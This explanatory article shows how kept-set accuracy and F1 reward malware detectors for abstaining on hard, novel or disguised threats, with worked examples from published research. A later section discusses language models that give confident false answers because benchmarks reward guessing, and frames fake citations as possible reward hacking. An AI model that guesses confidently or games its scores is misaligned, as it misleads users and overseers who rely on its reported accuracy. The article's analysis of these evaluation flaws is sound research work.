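# How accuracy scores reward cybersecurity classifiers for avoiding hard cases

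## What does it mean for a threat detector to abstain?

A threat detector is a program that examines files, messages or network connections and separates the malicious ones from the clean ones. Older products matched each file against a list of known threats. Many detectors now use machine learning to learn from labelled examples what malicious software tends to look like. Some detectors can abstain, which means they set a case aside without giving a verdict. Researchers also call this rejecting, deferring, referring or quarantining.

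Abstaining is often sensible. But a detector scored only on the cases it decides can raise its score by abstaining on the difficult ones, which in security often include new and disguised attacks. The evidence for this comes from research evaluations, and there seems to be no public report of a deployed product that learned to do it.

### From an app to a verdict

Suppose an Android torch app, whose only job is to switch on the light, asks for access to the owner's contacts. The detector first turns the app into features, which are measurable properties written as numbers. Drebin, an Android detector often used as a research baseline, extracts eight sets of features without running the app, including the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Each feature is 1 if the app has the property and 0 if it does not. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware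 Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) compared Android detectors on a version of this feature set with 10,000 features, in which the torch app would be a row of 10,000 ones and zeros, nearly all zeros.

A classifier then turns the row into a score. A linear model like Drebin's learns a weight for each feature in training, then adds up the weights of the features present in the app. Suppose the torch app's total comes to 0.55 when rescaled to run from 0 (surely clean) to 1 (surely malicious). With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier narrowly labels the app "malicious".

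A detector that can abstain applies a second test to decide whether to issue its verdict. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes such a system as a predictor, which produces the verdict, and a rejector, which issues or withholds it. The rejector often uses a confidence score, which ranks the detector's verdicts from most to least certain. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the probability of the more likely class as this score. For the torch app, that is 0.55. If the detector withholds every verdict with a confidence below 0.8, it sets aside the torch app and everything else it gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 of being malicious. Raising the threshold reduces the errors among the decided cases, but it also leaves fewer cases decided.

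### Counting right and wrong verdicts

The usual measures all come from four counts. Here is an invented test on 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, with a detector that never abstains:

| | Verdict: malicious | Verdict: clean |
|---|---|---|
| Truly malicious | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Truly clean | 30 false positives (FP) | 870 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 950 of 1,000, or 95%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, 80 of 110, or 73%. Recall is the share of malicious cases that the detector catches, 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which here is 160/210, or 76%. F1 does not include true negatives, so a detector cannot raise it by being right about the many easy clean files.

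Accuracy has no such protection, because a program that calls every app clean is still 90% accurate on data that is 90% clean, even though its recall and F1 are both zero. That proportion is realistic. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations for Security*, give 10% malware to 90% clean apps as the ratio to expect on Android, and they warn against reporting accuracy alone on data this imbalanced. Yan (2015), in *Be Sensitive to Your Errors*, makes the same point about training. A developer who searches for the most accurate classifier on data with few positive samples may end up with one that always answers "negative".

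The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that set off an alarm (30 of 900 in the table). It is also misleading when threats are rare. Pendlebury and colleagues note that where most traffic is benign, a rate of 0.1% can still mean millions of false alarms against only thousands of real detections.

None of these formulas includes abstention as a third verdict. A detector that abstains divides its cases into a kept set, which it decides, and a set-aside set, which it does not. Coverage is the share of all cases in the kept set. Whoever computes the score must choose whether to count the set-aside cases as errors or leave them out, and leaving them out can raise the score.

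### What makes a case hard

Detectors train on old files and classify new ones, so they can become less accurate as malicious and benign software changes over time. This change is called drift. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transcending TRANSCEND* that the security field uses the word for several different changes. Particular features can become more or less common. Malware as a whole can become more or less prevalent. Or the link between a file's features and whether it is malicious can change, as when a new kind of malware appears with the same features as harmless apps. In practice it is very hard to tell how much of a detector's error comes from each. The underlying cause is clearer, since malware authors make money by getting past detectors and so keep changing their software.

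Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes abrupt drift as the easiest to detect. Recurring drift does occur in practice. Industrial partners told Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), who report it in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, that old malware still circulates years after it first appeared.

New malware families, groups of related malicious programs, are a major cause of drift. Chow and colleagues examined an Android dataset in which new families steadily replaced those known in 2014 over the next four years. A second dataset for the same period showed no clear trend, and all five detectors they tested scored higher on it. So how much drift a detector appears to face depends partly on how the files were collected.

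In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) measured how several kinds of difficulty affect a malware classifier. They trained it on a year of files in six formats and tested it on files from the next twelve weeks. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every malicious file above every clean one. The classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test files, so a few weeks of drift alone did little harm. It scored 0.90 when the clean test files were mixed with 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training data. Another test used 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, had flagged at first. Products recognised these files only in scans at least 30 days later, and the classifier scored 0.57 on this test.

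The rarity of malicious files in the evasive test can explain only a small part of the drop to 0.57. This measure falls when threats are rarer, and malicious files made up only about 2% of that test, compared with half of the ordinary one. But they made up less than 1% of the new-family test, and the classifier still scored 0.90 there.

Attackers make some cases hard on purpose. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) recounts an attack on a deployed antivirus engine that was highly accurate by ordinary measures. Researchers reverse-engineered the engine and found that it strongly associated certain sequences of characters with benign files. When they attached such a sequence to a malicious file, the engine classified the file as clean. An engine fooled this way may be confident in its wrong answer, and a rejector that looks for low confidence will then miss the error. Herzog and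 colleagues describe such errors as silent to the rejection mechanism.

Benign software can also be hard to classify. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, a request for the phone's contacts is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app. Security Affairs' *Microsoft unveils Project Ire* attributes the continued reliance on expert review to the many software behaviours that do not clearly signal malice. If a harmless torch app and a malicious one have the same features, more training data will not help a classifier tell them apart. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstention in such cases ambiguity rejection, and use the term novelty rejection for cases unlike anything in the training data.

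A classifier can give a confident score to an app that resembles nothing it trained on, so abstaining only when scores are near the middle can miss new kinds of app. Barbero and colleagues instead compare the new app with earlier apps of the class that the classifier assigned to it. One simple way to do this is to measure each app's distance from the centre of that class. The method then calculates the share of earlier apps that were at least as far out as the new one. If 2 in 100 were, the verdict has a credibility of 0.02, and the method rejects it if that is below the threshold for the class. How well this works depends heavily on the measure of distance.

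### Why a detector should sometimes abstain

The argument for abstaining is that somebody else can judge the doubtful case better. Suppose a wrong verdict costs five times as much as a review by an analyst, and that the analyst gets it right. A verdict with more than a one-in-five chance of being wrong then costs more on average than a review, and the detector should abstain. This is where a confidence bar of 0.8 could come from. The torch app, with a 45% chance of error, carries an expected loss of 2.25 reviews, so sending it to the analyst is a bargain. (All this assumes that the confidence score is an honest probability, which it often is not.)

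Hendrickx and colleagues add that users may trust a system more if it avoids mistakes, and that people still save time if they have to step in for only a few cases. Doubtful cases can also be handled without a person. Barbero and colleagues suggest giving them a milder response. For example, if a detector confidently flags an account as fake, the owner would have to submit proof of identity, but if it flags the account without confidence, the owner would only get a CAPTCHA at the next login. They also recommend monitoring the abstention rate, because a rising rate is a sign that the model is ageing.

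The gold standard for classifying malware, according to Microsoft's *Project Ire* page, is to reverse-engineer everything a file does, which is slow work for experts. Project Ire, the company's autonomous malware classifier, tries to automate it. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, also from Microsoft, reports a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83 in an early test on Windows drivers. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a harder trial on about 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had not classified and that were waiting for expert review. Precision fell only to 0.89, but recall fell to 0.26, meaning the system found about a quarter of the malware. The two sets of files differ in more than difficulty, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the files left over by automated systems are harder and that a second automated opinion does not yet replace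 the expert.

### The forms abstention takes

In practice abstention turns up under several names, and some forms are easy to overlook.

- An explicit reject option, built into the model or bolted onto it. The rejector can be a filter in front of the classifier, or it can read the classifier's output, or the two can be one model. McFadden, Foley and colleagues took the last route in *DRMD* (2025), where a detector trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) has "reject" as one of its possible actions and can choose it as each sample arrives.
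- A verdict of "unknown" or "inconclusive". This is the reject option as the user sees it, a third label beside "malicious" and "clean".
- Escalation to an analyst, as with Microsoft's 4,000 files. Some production scanners, Herzog and colleagues note, quarantine a file whose risk exceeds a preset threshold and release it only after an analyst has vetted it.
- A scanner that skips a file because it cannot process it. Nobody may think of this as abstention, since no rejector is involved.

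Files that a detector skips deserve more suspicion than they get. Yan ran a standard disassembler, a tool that recovers a program's instructions, on a large malware collection, and it crashed on a significant portion of the samples. Joyce and colleagues observe that many malicious Windows programs do not parse correctly, especially packed (compressed or encrypted) or modified ones. They therefore made 88 features from the parser's errors and warnings, so that a classifier can use a parsing failure as evidence about the file.

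How a system records the failure also matters. Yan's system sorts malware into families using several classifiers, each with its own type of feature. When a type is missing, the system counts that classifier's result as "negative". The other classifiers can still flag the sample, but if none does, the record shows an ordinary negative verdict, with no sign that part of the analysis never happened. Another developer might log the same failure as "not scanned" and drop the file from the results.

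### Honest abstention and abstention for the score

Justified abstention and avoidance of hard cases look identical on a single file. They differ in why the developers set the confidence threshold where they did, and in whether anyone takes on the work of handling the cases below it. Tesseract, the open-source evaluation tool that Pendlebury and colleagues describe, leaves rejected predictions out of its performance results, which on its own would let a classifier raise its score by rejecting hard cases. Because manual inspection takes time, Tesseract also reports a quarantine cost alongside those results, so readers can see how much work the classifier leaves to others.

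Suppose the developers of the torch-app detector raise the confidence bar from 0.8 to 0.95 because that improves accuracy on the kept set. The detector now abstains on an app that scores 0.9, which it would have a 10% chance of misjudging. Under the assumptions above, a verdict on that app carries an expected loss of half a review, while an abstention uses a full one, so abstaining improves only the published accuracy. Developers can do this without intending to deceive anyone, simply by tuning the bar on a measure that ignores the apps below it.

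Even with a reasonable threshold, abstaining can improve only the score if nobody reviews the cases the detector sets aside. Suppose the torch app is malicious and the detector abstains, but no analyst examines it and the phone runs it anyway. The result for the owner is the same as if the detector had labelled the app "clean", but the miss isn't counted as a false negative.

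## When does abstaining on hard cases raise the score?

Setting aside one torch app hardly changes a detector's score, but setting aside a whole group of files that it often gets wrong changes the score a lot. For example, a hypothetical test set has 10,000 files, 1,000 of them malicious. Most of the 10,000 are easy to classify, but 800 are hard: 500 benign files that look suspicious and 300 malicious files that are new or disguised.

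| Group | Files | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benign | 8,500 | 85 | 1% |
| Hard benign | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Easy malicious | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Hard malicious | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| All files | 10,000 | 429 | 4.29% |

If the detector classifies every file, it gets 9,571 right, for an accuracy of 95.71%. It catches 806 of the 1,000 malicious files (686 easy and 120 hard), so its recall is 80.6%. It also raises 235 false alarms, and its F1 score is 79.0%.

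Suppose the developers set the confidence bar so that every easy file scores above it and every hard file scores below it. Real confidence scores don't separate files this neatly, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Decides all 10,000 | Abstains on the 800 hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Kept-set accuracy | 95.71% | 98.92% |
| Kept-set F1 | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| Kept-set recall | 80.6% | 98.0% |
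| Coverage | 100% | 92% |
| Threat coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Share of all malware caught | 80.6% | 68.6% |

Both columns show the same model, and none of its wrong verdicts have become right. The error rate on the cases it kept is a quarter of the original rate, but the detector catches 120 fewer threats.

Coverage of 92% sounds like a small concession. But the hard files are 8% of all files and 30% of the malware, so threat coverage drops much further, to 70%. Multiplying kept-set recall by threat coverage gives the share of all malware that the detector catches: 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686. A vendor who advertises the 98% and omits the 70% has published only the factor that went up. (How much harm the 300 set-aside threats do depends on who examines them, if anyone does.)

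### The condition for accuracy

Let the detector make E errors on N files, and let it then abstain on a group of n files that contains e of those errors. Its error rate goes from E/N to (E − e)/(N − n). The new rate is lower when

N(E − e) < E(N − n).

Subtracting NE from both sides leaves −Ne < −En, which is the same as

e/n > E/N.

Abstaining on a group of files raises accuracy on the remaining files exactly when the detector's error rate on that group is higher than its error rate on the whole set. Abstaining on the hard files therefore raises the score, because the detector's error rate is 41.25% (330/800) on those files and 4.29% on the whole set.

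The condition is easy to meet because the detector only has to do worse on a group than it does on average. If it were right about a group 95% of the time, its 5% error rate there would still exceed the 4.29% average, and abstaining on the whole group would raise the score.

Removing hard files also lowers the average error rate. Without the 800 hard files, the detector makes 99 errors on 9,200 files, an error rate of 1.08%, so a verdict with a 2% chance of being wrong now lowers the score. Under the earlier cost assumptions, abstaining was worthwhile only above a 20% chance of error. A developer who tunes for kept-set accuracy would abstain at just over 1%, and that threshold falls further with each group removed.

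The detector is likely to withhold malicious files next, though it can identify them only by its own verdicts. It calls 771 of the 9,200 kept files malicious, and 85 of those alarms are false, an error rate of 11%, even though it misjudges only 1% of the benign files. If it withholds every alarm, 8,429 "clean" verdicts remain, of which 14 are wrong. Kept-set accuracy rises to 99.83%, but the detector no longer catches any malicious files. It then resembles Yan's classifier that always answers "negative", but the problem is harder to spot because the detector never calls the withheld files clean.

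In the extreme case, the detector classifies only the one file it is surest about. If it gets that file right, its kept-set accuracy is 100%, with coverage of 0.01%. The score doesn't limit how often the detector can abstain, so a separate rule is needed, such as a minimum coverage or a penalty for each abstention.

Abstaining lowers accuracy when the error rate on the files set aside is below the overall error rate. Suppose the confidence score is poor and the detector sets aside 800 easy benign files, 8 of which it would have misclassified. That leaves 421 errors on 9,200 files, and accuracy falls from 95.71% to 95.42%. Abstaining at random would leave accuracy about the same. A rise in accuracy on the remaining files is therefore evidence that the detector can identify which of its verdicts are unreliable, which is useful, but not that it has become better at finding malware.

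### The condition for F1

The effect of an abstention on F1 depends on what the verdict would have been:

- If the detector would have correctly cleared the file, F1 does not change.
- If it would have made an error of either kind, F1 rises.
- If it would have detected a threat, F1 falls (unless it is already 100%).

To get the condition for a group, write E for all errors, FP + FN, and divide the top and bottom of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) by 2TP. This gives

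F1 = 1 / (1 + E/2TP).

The only quantity left is E/TP, the number of errors per detected threat, and F1 rises when that number falls. If the detector abstains on a group with e errors and t detected threats, the ratio becomes (E − e)/(TP − t). The same algebra as before shows that this is lower than E/TP when

e/t > E/TP.

Abstaining on a group of files raises F1 on the remaining files when the group has more errors per detected threat than the whole set does. On the 800 hard files, the classifier makes 330 errors and detects 120 threats, or 2.75 errors per detection. Across all 10,000 files, it makes 429 errors and detects 806 threats, or 0.53 errors per detection. Abstaining on the hard files therefore raises F1 by a wide margin, even though the classifier loses 120 detections.

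A detector can't raise its F1 by withholding every alarm, because F1 is zero when there are no true positives. But a "clean" verdict is either a true negative, which doesn't affect F1, or a missed threat, which lowers it. Abstaining on a file the detector would have called clean therefore never lowers kept-set F1 and sometimes raises it.

The extreme case is to withhold every "clean" verdict. In the example, the detector would then decide only the 1,041 files it calls malicious and set aside the other 8,959. Its kept-set recall would be 100%, because it would have no false negatives, and its F1 would rise from 79.0% to 87.3%. But it would catch the same 806 threats as before, and somebody else would have to sort through those 8,959 files to find the 194 malicious ones. A milder version is plausible, though no sensible product would go this far, because a developer who tunes on kept-set F1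 has no reason to clear a file if there is any doubt about it.

Abstaining on alarms can raise or lower the score. At the starting F1 of 79.0%, abstaining on a group of alarms raises it only if fewer than about 65% of them are genuine. Above that, losing the correct detections lowers the score more than removing the false alarms raises it.

Real malware detectors often fail the F1 condition. Herzog and colleagues gave each detector a fixed monthly quota of apps to abstain on, set the threshold for abstaining from its past confidence scores, and measured F1 on the remaining apps. Abstaining lowered F1 for most of the detectors. This happens when a detector's confidence score is a poor guide to its errors, so it abstains on too many malicious apps it would have caught, relative to the mistakes it avoids.

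Transcendent, the rejection method from Barbero and colleagues, raised the score in all four versions and at every quota. It sets its thresholds by searching for the highest F1 on the accepted cases, subject to a limit on how many cases it may reject. That limit has to be set separately because F1 on the accepted cases does not itself limit rejections.

### What happens when an abstention counts as wrong

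Full-set accuracy is the number of correct verdicts divided by all 10,000 files, including those the detector abstained on. By this measure, abstaining on the 800 hard files lowers accuracy from 95.71% to 91.01%, because the detector would have classified 470 of them correctly.

Abstaining never adds a correct verdict, so it can't raise full-set accuracy. A developer who tunes for this measure should therefore make the detector decide every file, even those it gets wrong more than half the time. For example, the detector gets 60% of the hard malicious files wrong, but deciding them still adds 120 correct verdicts. Full-set accuracy counts a wrong "clean" verdict on a malicious file the same as an "unknown", although the wrong verdict may do more damage.

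Dividing by all cases discourages abstention only if the numerator counts correct verdicts. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) defines two measures that count errors instead. Selective risk divides the number of wrong verdicts by the number of cases on which the system issued a verdict. It estimates the chance that an issued verdict is wrong. Generalized risk divides the same errors by the number of all cases, so it estimates the chance that any incoming case gets a wrong verdict and is not flagged for review.

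After the detector abstains on the hard files, its selective risk is 99/9,200, or 1.08%, and its generalized risk is 99/10,000, or 0.99%. Abstaining adds no errors to the numerator, so generalized risk can only fall or stay level as the detector abstains more, and it reaches zero when the detector decides nothing. Traub and colleagues propose averaging generalized risk over all thresholds rather than using it to judge a detector at one threshold, which prevents anyone from picking a flattering one.

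The 800 abstentions can therefore move the result in either direction:

| Treatment of an abstention | Decides all | Abstains on the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out (kept-set accuracy) | 95.71% | 98.92% |
| Count it as wrong (full-set accuracy) | 95.71% | 91.01% |
| Count it as no error (100% minus generalized risk) | 95.71% | 99.01% |

Whether abstaining raises accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, depends on the denominator. Dividing by the number of cases the classifier answered rewards it for abstaining on any case where it is less likely to be right than its average. Dividing by the total number of cases rewards guessing instead, because an abstention then lowers the score as much as a wrong answer. If a published figure doesn't state its denominator, readers can't tell which behaviour it rewards.

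### Language models and the reward for guessing

Most tests of language models count an abstention as wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this teaches models to guess. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

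Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should still guess. More formally, suppose a grader gives every response either 1 or 0, and always gives 0 to "I don't know". Some actual answer must earn the 1, so at least one answer has a better than zero chance of being right. Giving that answer scores higher on average than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. The malware detector loses 470 correct verdicts by abstaining for the same reason.

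This kind of grading is common. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10 and may give partial credit, though under its rubric "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

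Guessing scores better, and models learn to guess because developers respond to the scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to the earlier paper, that developers consider these scores when choosing data, architectures and algorithms. A technique that makes a model admit ignorance more often may lower its headline accuracy, which makes the technique hard to justify adopting.

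They tested this on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The technique was a basic consistency check in which each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood. Otherwise, the model abstained.

The published results give each model's share of correct answers, and also its correct answers minus its wrong ones. From these two figures one can work out roughly how accurate each model was on the questions it chose to answer:

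| Model | Accuracy on all questions, without and with the check | Accuracy on answered questions, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 55% → 63% |

The check made all four models look worse on one denominator and better on the other. It cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by about a third for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy on all questions would have rejected it every time. (The experiment used default settings, and Kalai and colleagues caution that it is not a controlled comparison between the models.)

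Two OpenAI models show the same effect without any added technique. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question.

This is good evidence that accuracy grading gives developers a reason to reject a technique that reduces false answers, but weaker evidence about why existing models hallucinate. The experiment did not compare models trained under different grading, and it does not show how often developers have rejected a technique for this reason.

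Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation and argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer continues text according to statistical associations between words. In their view, it has no internal sign that a fact is missing, so where its training data is thin, it produces text that fits those associations. If so, the model can only do what Kalai and colleagues call guessing, and no scoring rule could change that. Their evidence is the "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. It stopped every false answer in their experiments.

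The reply is right that a better scoring rule doesn't supply missing knowledge, but it overstates the opposing view. Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. If 20% of the birthdays in that collection appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the documents contain no errors. In their account, grading explains only why further training fails to remove the false answers.

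The SimpleQA results count against the stronger claim, that a model cannot detect when it should abstain. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes fewer errors as a result. The consistency check also removed many wrong answers without an outside source of facts, though Ackermann and Emanuilov could fairly reply that the check is itself an addition to the model. They concede much of the practical point by allowing that a model can learn to produce "I don't know" as another pattern of text, and that incentives may make guesses less frequent. In *Why language models hallucinate*, its post about the 2025 paper, OpenAI takes the opposite view, that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. A model that always abstains would avoid them, but this doesn't show how many correct answers a useful model would have to give up.

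The Licensing Oracle's success shows that outside checking works where a store of the right facts exists. A program that has those facts and can block answers should stop false ones whatever caused them, so this success doesn't show that different grading would fail.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study (its plan was fixed in advance), makes a narrower criticism. Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but never separate them by experiment. The study compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at retrieving answers to both, but the honest response differs, so a difference in behaviour is hard to attribute to ability alone. The study is presented as a complement to the incentive argument, not a correction of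 it. Although the arithmetic of guessing is certain, how much it explains language models' behaviour will remain uncertain until experiments of this kind give a clear answer.

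## How does a detector come to abstain on hard cases?

A malware detector can come to abstain on new threats without anyone intending it. It is enough for a person or program to compare versions of the detector and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the samples it doesn't abstain on. Similarly, developers can unintentionally make a language model guess by dropping a technique because it lowers the model's accuracy.

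Suppose two engineers each try to improve the detector from the 10,000-file example. One spends months reducing its error rate on the hard malicious files from 60% to 30%. The other keeps the same model and raises the confidence threshold until the detector abstains on all 800 hard files.

| | Better model, decides everything | Old model, abstains on the 800 hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Kept-set accuracy | 96.61% | 98.92% |
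| Kept-set F1 | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| Threats caught, of 1,000 | 896 | 686 |

The second version gets higher scores on both measures, although it catches 210 fewer threats. Combining the two changes doesn't make the first engineer's improvement show up in the scores either. As long as the hard files stay below the threshold, the better model scores 98.92% and 93.3%, the same as the old one, because the files it has learned to classify no longer count. A team that chooses its releases by these scores will see little benefit from studying new malware, and it may never notice that the scoring is the reason.

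A detector can come to abstain on hard cases after training, when developers set thresholds for the finished model, or during training, when the model learns to abstain while it learns to classify.

### Thresholds tuned after training

Transcendent, the rejection method from Barbero and colleagues, works on a finished classifier. It withholds a verdict if its credibility, the measure of how well the app fits its assigned class, is below the threshold for that class. One version of the method sets the two thresholds like this:

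1. Hold out a tenth of the training apps, train the classifier on the rest, and let it classify the apps it has not seen.
2. Calculate the credibility of each of those verdicts, then repeat with the next tenth until every training app has a verdict and a credibility.
3. Pick a random pair of thresholds, drop every verdict that falls below them, and calculate F1 on the verdicts that remain.
4. Try up to 100,000 pairs, and keep the pair with the highest F1 among those that drop less than 15% of the apps.

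The search compares only F1 scores, so the detector ends up abstaining on whatever the classifier tends to get wrong. This includes new or disguised malware, even though nobody designed the search to avoid it.

Barbero and colleagues note that without a limit on rejections, a detector could easily reach a high F1 by accepting very few of its verdicts. They set the limit at 15% with analysts' workload in mind. On their data, that came to about 20 rejected apps a day, well below an outside estimate that an average company can label 80 a day.

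A limit of this kind caps the number of abstentions, but the search still maximizes F1 on the files the detector keeps. In the 10,000-file example, it would allow almost 1,500 abstentions. Abstaining on the 800 hard files uses a little over half of those and raises F1 from 79.0% to 93.3%. The search can then raise the threshold for "clean" verdicts, since setting aside a "clean" verdict never lowers this F1. If the 14 malicious files that the detector still misses are among its 600 least credible "clean" verdicts, dropping all 600 raises F1 to 94.2%, even though the other 586 are benign files that the detector classified correctly.

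Barbero and colleagues trained and tuned the method on Android apps from 2014, then tested it month by month on apps from the next four years. Without abstention, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. They tried three versions of Transcendent, which differ in how they divide up the training apps, and two of them kept F1 above 0.8 for two years on the apps they decided. The third did better still. These are the average F1 scores over the four years:

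| Version | All apps, no abstention | Kept apps | Set-aside apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten splits, one final model | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 |
| One split | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| Ten models that vote | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |

The last column is the F1 that the classifier would have had on the apps it set aside. F1 ignores true negatives, so a zero means that the classifier would have caught none of the malware in that group, though it could still have cleared benign apps correctly. Barbero and colleagues take the zeros to mean that it would have misclassified every app it set aside, which is more than F1 can show. The zeros are still a strong result, because they mean that the first two versions gave up no detections by abstaining.

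The gain depended on the credibility measure. When Barbero and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the classifier's own probabilities, average F1 on the kept apps was only 0.531 and 0.532 for two versions. For the single-split version, it fell from 0.405 without abstention to 0.388 with it. Searching for the highest F1 on kept old apps can therefore fail to raise F1 on new ones if the confidence score is poor.

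The limit on abstentions also applied only to the old apps. Once the thresholds were fixed, the abstention rate began near 15% and rose each year. Over the whole test, Transcendent set aside an average of about 26 apps a day. As the unaided classifier got worse, Transcendent set aside a growing share of the malicious apps but a fairly steady share of the benign ones. Barbero and colleagues consider this the right behaviour as long as the withheld verdicts would have been wrong, and they point out that a classifier that was always wrong should abstain on everything. The argument is sound if somebody examines the apps that were set aside. But a customer who sees only an F1 of 0.8 on the kept apps each year cannot tell that the detector is deciding a shrinking share of the threats.

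Developers can instead look for the thresholds that set aside the fewest apps while keeping F1 at or above a chosen minimum. Barbero and colleagues did this in another test, requiring an F1 of at least 0.8 on the old data. The abstention rate then stayed below 10% for the whole period, and F1 on the apps the detector kept declined instead. Drift hurt the detector in both tests, but in the second it lowered the published score.

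The voting version accepts a verdict when more than half of its ten models classify it as credible, and developers can make it stricter by requiring more votes. When Barbero and colleagues required all ten, the detector eventually abstained on every app, so its kept-set F1 was undefined because there were no verdicts to score.

### Abstention learned in training

A confidence threshold only selects which verdicts to keep from a model that is already trained. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri instead train two functions together, one that classifies and one that decides whether to abstain. With a simple linear model, a threshold withholds the verdicts nearest the boundary between the classes. A separate abstention function can also learn to withhold verdicts far from the boundary if the training data shows that the classifier is often wrong there.

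Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the system has done and that the training process tries to make small. For each case, the loss in *Learning with Rejection* is:

- 0 for a right verdict
- 1 for a wrong verdict
- c for an abstention, where c is a fixed cost between 0 and 1

Suppose a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of c. If the system has a chance p of being wrong about a case, its expected loss from giving a verdict is p, so it should abstain when p is at least c. The earlier assumption that a wrong verdict is as bad as five reviews corresponds to c = 0.2.

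Cortes and colleagues point out that there is no reason to abstain when c is 0.5 or more, because even a coin toss is wrong only half the time. When c is 0, the best solution is to abstain on everything, because abstaining carries no penalty. They call this solution trivial and exclude it by requiring c to be above zero.

A penalty just above zero isn't much safer. The table gives the total loss on the 10,000 files under four policies, with the lowest in each row in bold. The third policy abstains on the 800 hard files and on the 771 other files that the detector would call malicious.

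| Cost of abstaining, c | Decide everything | Abstain on hard files | Abstain on hard files and all alarms | Abstain on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **429** | 499 | 800 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 429 | **259** | 328 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 429 | 139 | **93** | 500 |
| 0.001 | 429 | 100 | 16 | **10** |

As abstaining gets cheaper, the detector first gives up the hard files, then every alarm, then everything. By the third stage it no longer detects any malware itself. Alarms go early because 11% of them are false even on the easy files, so abstaining on them pays at any cost below 0.11. (In a real detector some alarms are much surer than others, and the surest would survive longer.)

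Cortes and colleagues suggest that where one class is rare, developers may want to keep c below that class's share of the data. In the example this means below 0.1, since a program that calls every file clean already has an average loss of 0.1. But at c = 0.1 the third policy already has a slightly lower total loss than the second, 171 against 179. The underlying problem is that this loss treats a missed threat and a false alarm as equally bad. If missed threats are given more weight, the balance between the policies changes.

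The value of the third policy depends on whether analysts examine the 1,571 files it sets aside. Those files include 986 of the 1,000 malicious ones, so analysts with time to examine every one would find nearly all the malware. If nobody examines them, the detector will catch at most 14 of the malicious files.

Developers often don't know what an abstention should cost. They can fix the share of cases that the system must decide instead, and let training find the lowest error rate within that limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, built an image classifier this way. One part of the network labels the image and another decides whether to give the label, and training minimises

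selective risk + 32 × (shortfall in coverage)².

The shortfall is the amount by which coverage is below the target, or zero if the target is met. With a target of 90%, a network that abstained on everything would incur a penalty of 32 × 0.9², or about 26, far more than it could gain by avoiding errors. But a shortfall of one percentage point adds only 0.003.

Geifman and El-Yaniv explain the idea with an exam that has ten questions, one on each topic of the course, of which students answer any five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob's mother makes him study all ten. They imply that Alice will do better. A network trained for partial coverage is like Alice because its training can focus on the cases it will classify. This is a good plan when the student picks the questions, but attackers choose what a malware detector faces, and they would choose the kinds of cases it neglected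 in training.

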